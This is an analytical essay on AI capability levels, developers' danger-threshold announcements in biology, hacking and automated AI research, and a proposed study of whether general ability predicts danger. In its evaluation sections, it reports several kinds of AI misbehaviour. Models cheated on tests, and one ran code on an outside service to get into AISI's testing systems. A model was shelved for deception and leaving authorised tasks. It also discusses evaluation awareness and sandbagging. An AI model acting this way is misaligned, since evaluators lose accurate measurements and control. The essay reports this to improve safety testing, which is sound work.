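Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest model in November, could do this. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

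1. Anthropic observes or expects general capabilities to improve at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI.
2. That pace is also twice the fastest the company has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
3. Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or chips.
4. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

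In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, by the calculation used earlier for partial automation.

Unlike the thresholds for biology and hacking, this one is defined by how fast general ability rises. A general capability score can therefore help detect it, if people track how fast the score rises rather than how high it is. The July 2026 version adds that a constant or slowing pace does not count, even if progress would be much slower without AI. For example, if chips and human ideas contributed half as much as before and AI exactly made up the loss, AI would account for half of progress, but the pace would be unchanged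 and the threshold would not be met.

Anthropic's statements on the subject changed quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, placed that model well below the company's human researchers and called the risk low. (A system card is the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes with it.)

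*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares Anthropic's next statements, which came in securities filings. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote that Mythos 5.2 alone did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

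The two November statements are compatible, since one is about a model and the other about the company. Allowing for expectations also makes sense, because by the time benchmark scores rise faster, the research that caused the rise is already over. But outsiders would struggle to check a forecast. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models, the expected speed-up or the date, and METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts because the company had redacted them.

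Assessors disagreed about when Anthropic crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version and considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra, who had read only the public version of METR's assessment, concluded on 6 November that the company had already crossed it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed with the decision about Mythos 5.2.

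### The thresholds in order of date

The table lists the first announcements for each danger, along with OpenAI's claim about AGI. The earlier entries come from Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, and Google DeepMind's model reports.

| Date | Developer and model | Threshold or level | What the developer announced |
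|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Biology, known weapons | Could not rule it out |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hacking | Early warning only |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology, High | Treated as reached, without definitive evidence |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Biology | Early warning only |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Hacking, High | Treated as reached, without definitive evidence |
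| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Hacking, Critical | Could not rule it out; placed at Critical in September |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | AGI | "Welcome to the AGI era" |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, no single model | AI research | Met, on the basis of expected progress |

An early warning means that a model did well enough on tests to prompt a closer look, not that it reached the threshold. OpenAI has no entry for AI research because it rated GPT-5.6 Sol below High in that area. Anthropic has no entry for hacking because its policy has no hacking threshold.

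In most of these cases, the developer could not rule out the ability, which is a weaker finding than showing that the model had it. Anthropic later became more definite about biology, and by September 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities.

Developers had little warning of some results. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion about Astra the night before, based on experts' assessments and tests from the previous few days. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI had more warning in biology, where it described its preparations in June 2025, the month before it released ChatGPT agent. That warning came from watching its models approach the biology threshold, not from their level of general capability.

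### OpenAI's AGI claim

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the "AGI era" remark at a press briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers the model the likely start of AGI. Brockman was less definite when questioned. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

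The claim is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's systems had reached any particular level. Brockman did not name a test that Astra had passed, and AGI is not one of OpenAI's five levels. He also pointed out that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. A company can announce AGI more freely when the announcement has no consequences for it. If a law attached duties to the term, developers would have a reason to avoid using it.

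OpenAI did not need any authority's approval to launch GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government review Brockman cited was voluntary and that Europe has no check before release.

If the remark is taken as the date of AGI, several dangers came before AGI. By then, Anthropic had been unable to rule out the biology threshold for 15 months, and OpenAI had treated a model as High in biology for more than 13 months and in hacking for seven. A regulator who exempted every system short of AGI from danger tests would have exempted all of those models. If the developers' precautions were reasonable, this is strong evidence against the screening claim with AGI as the cut-off.

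The dates don't show whether a lower cut-off would work. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic announced a level for Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent on any scale of general capability, so the table doesn't show which level the models had reached when the biology safeguards began. Judging a lower cut-off requires testing weaker models directly, as in the tests where early language models outscored biologists.

Morris and colleagues expected misuse to be the main risk below the Expert level and loss of control to come later, and the record also fits that order. This is a weak test of their levels, though, because they didn't say when misuse would become severe.

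The AI research threshold may have been crossed before AGI, not after it as the table suggests. METR thought a crossing by mid-July was plausible, which would be seven weeks before Brockman's remark. Anthropic's announcement came nearly ten weeks after the remark, so the two dates for the threshold are almost 17 weeks apart.

Whether dangerous capabilities in biology came before or after those in AI research depends on where developers set the thresholds. Anthropic treated CB-1, its biology threshold for helping novices, as reached about 18 months before it announced that it had met the AI research threshold. But in September 2026 it judged that its best model still fell short of CB-2, the threshold for replacing leading specialists, and in November Mowshowitz agreed with the same decision about Mythos 5.2.

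### Why announcements are imperfect evidence of ability

The date when a model triggers stricter safeguards depends partly on what its developer has to prove. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could keep the lighter ASL-2 safeguards only if its abilities were far enough from every threshold, so Anthropic could apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 without showing that the model had reached one. If the policy had required proof of danger, ASL-3 would have applied to Opus 4 later.

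Suppose, for example, that two developers have identical models, and that as evidence accumulates, the estimated probability that the models have crossed a threshold rises from zero by five percentage points a month. A developer that acts at 10% would make its announcement after two months, while one that waits for 50% would make it after ten. The dates would suggest that the first developer was eight months ahead, even though the models were the same.

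Threshold definitions also change. Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in April and July. The same model might therefore have been on different sides of a threshold in March and August.

A missing announcement is equally ambiguous. Anthropic has never announced a hacking threshold, but its September system card called the hacking abilities of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the strongest of any model it had released. These are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic limited the more permissive version to vetted users because of the danger. Someone who relied only on threshold announcements would have missed that danger.

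Mowshowitz objects that the final decisions are "a function of vibes" because Anthropic gathers data, sees the numbers go up, and then decides whether they are high enough. In one biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that this was not enough for CB-2 but wanted to know what number would have been enough. Without a set number, a model could cross the threshold through a series of small increases, none of which looks decisive.

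### The choice of trigger

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that policy should depend on particular abilities, namely cyberattacks, virology and AI research, because AI's abilities arrive unevenly. Another reason for this approach is that different dangers need different safeguards. Filters that block questions about pathogens do nothing to stop an employee from misusing an internal research agent, which calls for other safeguards, such as logging the agent's work. A developer might learn from a model's general level that it needs safeguards, but would still have to find out which ones.

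Using a separate trigger for each danger has two drawbacks. Somebody has to build and run a good test for each one, and AISI spent five months on a hacking range that the strongest models solved immediately. The tests also cover only the dangers each company lists, and the companies' lists differ. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation, which isn't among OpenAI's tracked areas or Anthropic's four thresholds. OpenAI acknowledges through its Research Categories that some risks don't yet have good tests.

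A general trigger such as training compute is much easier to apply than a test for a specific danger, because a developer can estimate compute before training begins, whereas most danger tests need a model that already exists. It could also cover a model with a danger that nobody had thought to test for. But the trigger only requires somebody to examine the model and can't identify the danger itself, so its value depends on what they examine and whether they look beyond known dangers.

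Anthropic (2026) proposed a general trigger for US legislation in June. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial conditions would exempt small companies, even one that built a specialised hacking model.

Anthropic acknowledged that dangerous models may need less compute over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. If methods became three times as efficient each year, which Anthropic gives as an example of normal progress, an ability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later. A fixed compute limit that originally caught models with that ability would then miss new ones. Lowering the limit ninefold would cover them again, but it would also cover many harmless models.

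The two kinds of trigger can work together, as they do in the EU, where passing a general limit leads to tests for particular dangers. Anthropic also publishes an extra risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed. Using general ability to require more testing is much safer than using it to exempt a model from testing, because the money wasted on an unnecessary test matters less than the severe harm a missed danger may cause. Such a system still needs another way to catch small or specialised models.

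### Safety decisions based on behaviour

Some decisions depend on alignment rather than ability. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

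Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking abilities it rated Critical. So the company had accepted that level of ability with safeguards, but it did not accept bad behaviour in the next model. Neither a general capability level nor a danger threshold would have led to that decision, because both measure what a model can do.

For a similar reason, Anthropic in 2026 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from very low to low. It attributed the change, discussed in its August risk report, to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in hacking tests, not to an increase in its models' capabilities.

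OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It broke into AISI's hardest simulated network faster and more cheaply than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI had not been waiting for a less capable model.

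## Evaluations that would test the link

Developers, testers and benchmark makers gathered most of the evidence so far for other purposes, and few had to predict the results in advance. A fair test would define the capability levels and danger thresholds first, assess the same models against both, and check whether the levels predict danger better than simpler indicators do. Researchers have built several parts of such a study but don't seem to have combined them.

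### Fixing the levels and thresholds first

Each level needs a test and a pass mark. The researchers might, for example, classify a system as an Agent if it completes, without help, at least 80% of tasks that take a skilled person two working days, in three unrelated fields. If the levels then fail the Guttman test for a fixed order, the researchers should treat each level as a separate predictor.

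Each danger also needs an observable threshold. For hacking, it could be taking over a simulated, defended company network in at least half of attempts. For biology, it could be doubling novices' success at a set of harmless laboratory tasks. AI research is harder because the existing thresholds describe a company's pace of work. Assessors may disagree about when a company crossed one, as METR and Anthropic did over Anthropic's July models, so a study could record the earliest and latest plausible dates for the crossing.

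The researchers have to publish these choices before they test anything, because comparing several levels with several dangers gives them many chances to find a pattern by luck. Five levels and three dangers make 15 pairs. If no level predicted any danger, but each pair still had a 5% chance of looking significant, at least one pair would look significant 54% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁵, if the pairs were independent).

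### Measuring ability and danger separately

The general capability score must exclude any test of the danger it is meant to predict. A score for predicting hacking can't contain hacking exercises or questions about cybersecurity, which made up half of Shanghai AI Lab's score. Programming tests are a harder case, since hackers need to program. Researchers could calculate the score with and without them. If the score predicted hacking well only when it included programming, a programming test could replace the general score.

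The scale also has to stay fixed while models improve. The ADeLe Team, which has its own method of scoring models, argues that scores built by comparing models with one another shift whenever the set of models changes. If every current model reads equally well, reading explains none of the differences between them and drops out of the analysis, but it would reappear if someone added a few models that read poorly. The study should therefore choose its tests and weights once, using older models, and apply them unchanged to new ones.

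Knowledge questions alone are not enough to measure dangerous capabilities. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety results, predicts that relying on multiple-choice questions will lead assessors to misjudge real risks, and lists weapons and hacking knowledge as the first priority for further testing. Assessors can test hacking by having a model attempt a whole operation on a simulated network. For biology, the best measure is uplift, but trials with people are too expensive to repeat for every model. With groups the size of those in the Active Site trial, comparing 40 models against one shared internet-only group would take about 3,150 people. A realistic study would give every model the same long on-screen tasks and run laboratory trials for perhaps three or four models at different levels of general capability.

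Noisy danger tests would make the ladder look worse than it is. If a test's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between models, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of general score × reliability of danger test)

If the true correlation is 0.85, and the general score has a reliability of 0.95 but the danger test only 0.5, the study would find a correlation of about 0.59. Repeating each task helps because the same system can produce very different results on the same task, especially one with many steps, as Burnell and colleagues note.

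Testers also need to check whether a model passed by cheating. AISI found models trying to cheat in its capability tests. In one case, AISI had set up a hacking task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's testing systems. That attempt is worrying in itself, but an answer stolen this way should not count as skill at the original task.

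### Choosing the models

A convenient sample of famous models would repeat the weaknesses of the existing studies. A better set of 40 might contain:

- 16 general models from a single three-month period, so that newer models' advantage at everything can't produce the correlation
- 8 older or smaller general models
- 8 open-weight models, some of them in versions that other people have retrained
- 8 specialised systems, such as biological design tools and models trained for hacking

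The specialised systems matter most for the screening claim. Many of them couldn't attempt the general tests, so a regulator relying on the ladder would place them on the bottom level. The researchers should also report results by model family, because four versions of one model aren't independent pieces of evidence.

### Forecasting unreleased models

To test the timing claim, researchers need models that nobody has yet tested for dangerous capabilities. A developer would give one team an unreleased model's general capability score. That team would predict the model's score on dangerous capability tests and file the prediction with a third party before a second team ran the tests.

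Few models cross a danger threshold in any one year, so counting crossings would produce very little data. The researchers can get a result from every model by converting its error into months:

months ahead of forecast = (actual danger score − predicted score) / usual monthly rise

If the forecast score was 60, the model scored 72, and leading models usually gain two points a month, the dangerous capability arrived six months earlier than forecast. The study should report the average size of the errors, because errors of six months early and six months late would otherwise cancel out. It should also report the largest early error, because only early arrivals leave a developer without safeguards.

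Forecasts may work within one generation of models and fail at the next. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared several ways of predicting newer models' abilities. All but one became less accurate the further the new models surpassed the reference models. The exception had an AI judge compare transcripts from two models at a time, but even this method underestimated reasoning models when the judge predated them. A study that ended before a change like the arrival of reasoning models could show small errors and still forecast the next model poorly, so researchers would need to continue it over several generations.

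### Three rivals for the ladder

A ladder that predicts danger is useful only if nothing cheaper predicts it as well. It should have to beat three rivals: the model's release date, its training compute, and a short direct test of the danger, such as a one-day set of hacking exercises. For the timing claim, the comparison could be

skill = 1 − (ladder's average error / rival's average error)

If the ladder's forecasts miss by four months on average and forecasts from release dates miss by five, the ladder's skill is 0.2. A skill of zero or below would mean that the ladder's forecasts are no better than those from release dates.

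Measuring a model's general capability level also gives no earlier warning than testing directly for a dangerous capability, because both require a finished model, or at least an early version of one. Supporters of using levels would have to show that measuring them is cheaper, that they cover dangers that lack good tests, or that developers can forecast a model's level months ahead more accurately than they can forecast the dangerous capability itself.

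### A worked example of screening

Suppose full tests for dangerous capabilities show that 10 of the 40 models are dangerous. A regulator had planned to test only models that reached a certain level of general capability. Twelve models reached it, and seven of those are dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the rung | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Below the rung | 3 | 25 | 28 |
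| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The rung correctly flags 7 of the 10 dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 safe ones. Its overall accuracy of 80% (32 of 40 models) means little, because labeling every model safe would be 75% accurate without identifying any dangerous ones.

Reaching the rung does help predict whether a model is dangerous. A model that reached it has a 58% chance of being dangerous (7/12), compared with 11% for a model below it (3/28). If the regulator could run only 12 tests, testing the models that reached the rung would find seven dangerous ones, while choosing 12 at random would find three on average.

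The screening claim is stronger, because it lets the regulator assume that the other 28 models are safe. The false alarms lead to five unnecessary tests. The three dangerous models that the rule misses go into use with no danger test and perhaps no safeguards. Compared with testing everything, the regulator saves 28 tests and misses three dangerous models, so the rule is worthwhile only if missing one is less bad than running about nine tests (28/3). A missed model won't necessarily cause any harm, but even a small chance of severe harm would outweigh the expense of nine tests.

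Lowering the general-ability cutoff for testing would catch more of the dangerous models but save less work. If the weakest of the three missed models ranked 30th for general ability, the regulator would have to test the top 30 models to catch all ten dangerous ones, and would save only ten tests. If a dangerous specialised model ranked last, the regulator would have to test every model.

Adding weak models to the sample could hide the problem. With 60 more tiny, harmless models below the rung, only 3.4% of the models there would be dangerous (3/88) and overall accuracy would rise to 92%, but the rung would still miss three of the ten dangerous models. The share of dangerous models that the rung catches is therefore the better measure, provided the study includes the kinds of dangerous model that people could build.

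To compare the rung with other predictors, the researchers would use each one to select 12 models. Perhaps the 12 newest would include six of the dangerous models, the 12 with the most training compute also six, and the 12 with the best results on the short hacking test nine. The rung, with seven, would then have done slightly better than release date and training compute, and worse than the short test. But these differences are small. If the short test caught the same seven models as the rung and two more, its lead would depend on those two models, and chance alone would favour it on both a quarter of the time.

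Ten dangerous models are also too few to show that screening is safe. The rung caught 70% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%. Even if it had caught all ten, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%. To show with 95% confidence that the rung misses fewer than 5% of dangerous models, researchers would need to see it catch 59 in a row. There may not be 59 independent dangerous models to test, so this kind of study could refute the screening claim much more easily than establish it.

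### Why a level belongs to a whole system

The example assumes that each model has one level. In practice, a model's results also depend on the software, tools and computing budget used with it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, argues that a claim about a model's abilities describes only a test configuration if it leaves out the elicitation. It also cites an earlier METR finding that, on some agent tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between versions of a model.

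GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are an extreme case. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on the benchmark's semi-private games under two setups. In the standard setup, the model could carry forward only notes it wrote itself. The other setup kept the model's private reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

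| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup that kept the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The model's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in the other, at about $19,000. Lower spending therefore doesn't explain the standard setup's lower score. If a capability threshold were set at 80%, the model would miss it at every level of effort in the standard setup and clear it at every level in the other.

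OpenAI had noticed the problem before Astra. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company credits the same two changes for GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier jump to 38.3%, and estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same explanation. ARC Prize now reports both setups because the standard one compares models under identical conditions, while the other measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

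A study of the ladder needs the second kind of result, because a capable attacker would use those features. It also needs equally good elicitation on the general and danger tests. If testers measured Astra's general level with the standard setup and its hacking with a better one, Astra could appear to be a dangerous model below the rung. This would count as a miss for the ladder, even though the difference in setups caused it.

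The opposite mistake is to credit one system with another's work. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that, within days of Brockman's remark about the "AGI era", OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. The proof is strong evidence of what OpenAI can do, but it shouldn't raise Astra's level.

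#### Computing budgets

The amount of computing power a model may use during a test can make a capability appear to arrive a year earlier or later. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the length of hacking tasks that the leading models could complete with 80% reliability from roughly two hours to 14. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, this sevenfold increase equals about 13 months of progress. The higher limit also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper.

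AISI recommends reporting a curve of results at different compute budgets. A score that is still rising when the test stops is only a lower limit on the model's ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a time limit or a cap on the number of turns can flatten the curve, so a flat curve doesn't always show the model's limit. For hacking, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the score, which might let testers estimate results at large budgets from results at smaller ones. Extra computing power helps less where a model can't check its own work. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

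#### Retrained models and models that recognise tests

An open-weight model's general capability level may change after release because other people can retrain it. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI says that tests of open models should cover a reasonable range of the changes a malicious user could make. OpenAI did this with its own open model, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that retraining the model for harmful purposes improved its results, especially in biology, though on average it stayed below OpenAI's o3. The ladder study should treat a retrained version as a separate system and measure both its general level and its dangerous abilities. If the dangerous abilities increase while the general level stays the same, that would count against the screening claim.

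Some models also recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In 43% of transcripts, Anthropic's scoring linked signs of this awareness inside the model to a choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

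Those audits examined propensities, so they don't show that Mythos 5.2 hid any skills. But a model that deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous capabilities would look safer than it was, and the ladder's prediction would look correct. To check for this, researchers could compare a model's scores on matched tasks that look more and less like tests. A large gap would be a reason to discard the result.

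### ADeLe

ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels) is the most developed attempt to predict a model's success on tasks it hasn't tried. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which later appeared in *Nature*. ADeLe rates each task from 0 to 5 or more on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. A language model assigns the ratings using written rules, so nobody has to rate thousands of tasks by hand.

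A system's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. In a simplified example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because the task needs level 4 on the second scale and the system has only level 2. A single general score wouldn't show why. The abilities also don't depend on which other models the researchers tested, which avoids the shifting scale that the ADeLe Team criticises.

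Zhou and colleagues rated the demands of 16,108 questions and tested 15 models on them. For each model, they trained a simple statistical program to predict from these ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. They scored the program by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Questions to predict | Average result |
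|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 |
| Questions from whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 |

The last row is the most relevant to danger, because a test of hacking or laboratory work would be a new benchmark. The decline was also larger for reasoning models, which are more similar to today's leading systems. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure seems to be the same measure for familiar tasks, on which GPT-4o scored 0.88, rather than the share of correct predictions.

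These results are about predicting which questions a given model will get right. Screening requires predicting which models can do a given dangerous job, and a method could be good at the first and poor at the second. Also, few of ADeLe's tasks require a model to act as an agent, few are very hard, and its models date from early 2025 or before. ADeLe's "volume" demand, roughly the time a task would take a person, may help predict performance on longer tasks, since the ADeLe Team found it very predictive.

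To test the ladder with ADeLe, researchers would have to rate the demands of complete hacking operations and biological tasks, predict which recent models could do them, and then run the tests. If the full profile predicted the results well and a single level did not, that would be strong evidence that merging the profile into one level loses the important information. Testers could also rate a dangerous task once and estimate every later model's chances of completing it without repeating the whole test, though they would need to keep checking those estimates against real results.

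### FUSE

FUSE starts from the dangers instead. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 commercial models in biology and chemistry and gave each a profile with three parts:

- Knowledge is the model's ability on 3,773 multiple-choice questions.
- Defence is how well the model holds out over five rounds of increasing pressure to help with something harmful.
- Harm combines how often the model complies with a set of risky technical questions and how usable its answers are when it does.

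The researchers chose not to add these up, because the parts use different units and describe different steps towards misuse. Their results support this decision. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge scores, but Opus 4 scored 89.9 out of 100 for defence and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.2. Knowledge scores rose over time in every model family with several releases. Defence scores improved greatly in OpenAI's models but stayed below 75 in DeepSeek's.

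Jin and colleagues call the whole profile "dangerous capability", but defence and compliance rate reflect a model's propensities and its developer's filters, not its ability. Part of the 30-point gap between Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 comes from such filters. Opus 4 returned nothing in 68% of turns, and Jin and colleagues counted these as refusals. In conversations with at least one visible reply, Opus 4 scored 72.8, which narrows the gap to about 13 points.

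The usability of a model's answers is the part of the profile closest to ability, but the test hardly separates old models from new ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 69.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 72.8, although GPT-5.5 answered 80% of the chemistry questions correctly and GPT-3.5-Turbo 44%. The test is probably too blunt, since the grader was GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, though both models may give answers of similar practical value to these questions. The grader's harm scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with those of three human experts and were 18 points higher on average. Jin and colleagues therefore use the scores to rank models and not to measure absolute risk, so the scores can't establish whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

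In FUSE, the correlation between knowledge and the usability of harmful answers was 0.47, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.85, which is consistent with either a strong link or none. To test whether dangerous capabilities rise with general capability, FUSE would need a separate general score, many more models, and tasks that continue until somebody can check the outcome. It currently leaves out long autonomous work and anything in a physical laboratory, and only 304 of its knowledge questions concern specific hazards. Its hacking version is a trial run with three old models. All three got at least 98% of the knowledge questions right, so there is almost no variation for a general score to predict.

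### Who could run the study

The empty replies in FUSE illustrate the limits of testing from outside. A university team with ordinary paid access can measure what a company's service returns, but not what the model would have written without the filter. The full study requires models with their safeguards switched off, unreleased models for the forecasts, and large computing budgets.

AISI is probably best placed to run the danger tests. By late 2025, it had studied more than 30 leading systems in fields including hacking, chemistry and biology. It also has government funding and, by its own account, priority access to top models. Epoch AI maintains a general index that could supply the general capability levels, once Epoch removes the tests that overlap with AISI's. The two teams should work separately until the forecasts are final, so that neither can adjust its scores to fit the other's.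 METR could judge the AI research thresholds, because it has worked with a developer's internal data.

METR's work at Anthropic also shows what companies may ask for in return. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it said it redacted heavily to avoid helping competitors move faster. In exchange, METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

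A similar agreement might be enough for the ladder study, because its main results are a few summary figures that reveal little about how a company trains its models. The researchers could publish the number of dangerous models caught and missed and the forecast errors in months, while an independent auditor checked the underlying scores. Companies would have to agree to this before seeing the results, because if a developer could withdraw a model after an embarrassing forecast, the published errors would be too small. Companies might resist disclosing training compute, which they may consider a trade secret, but the study needs it to compare the ladder with compute as a predictor.

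Some secrecy would protect the public as well as the companies. Publishing the danger tasks could help people misuse models, and the answers could leak into the training data of later ones. Jin and colleagues release their sensitive prompts and the models' answers only to vetted researchers. A small model that anyone can download and that crosses a danger threshold far below the rung would be the most informative case, and the hardest to handle. Naming it would let other researchers check the finding, but would also tell attackers which model to use. The researchers would need to agree in advance whom to warn and how long to wait before publishing the name, and they couldn't recall copies already downloaded.
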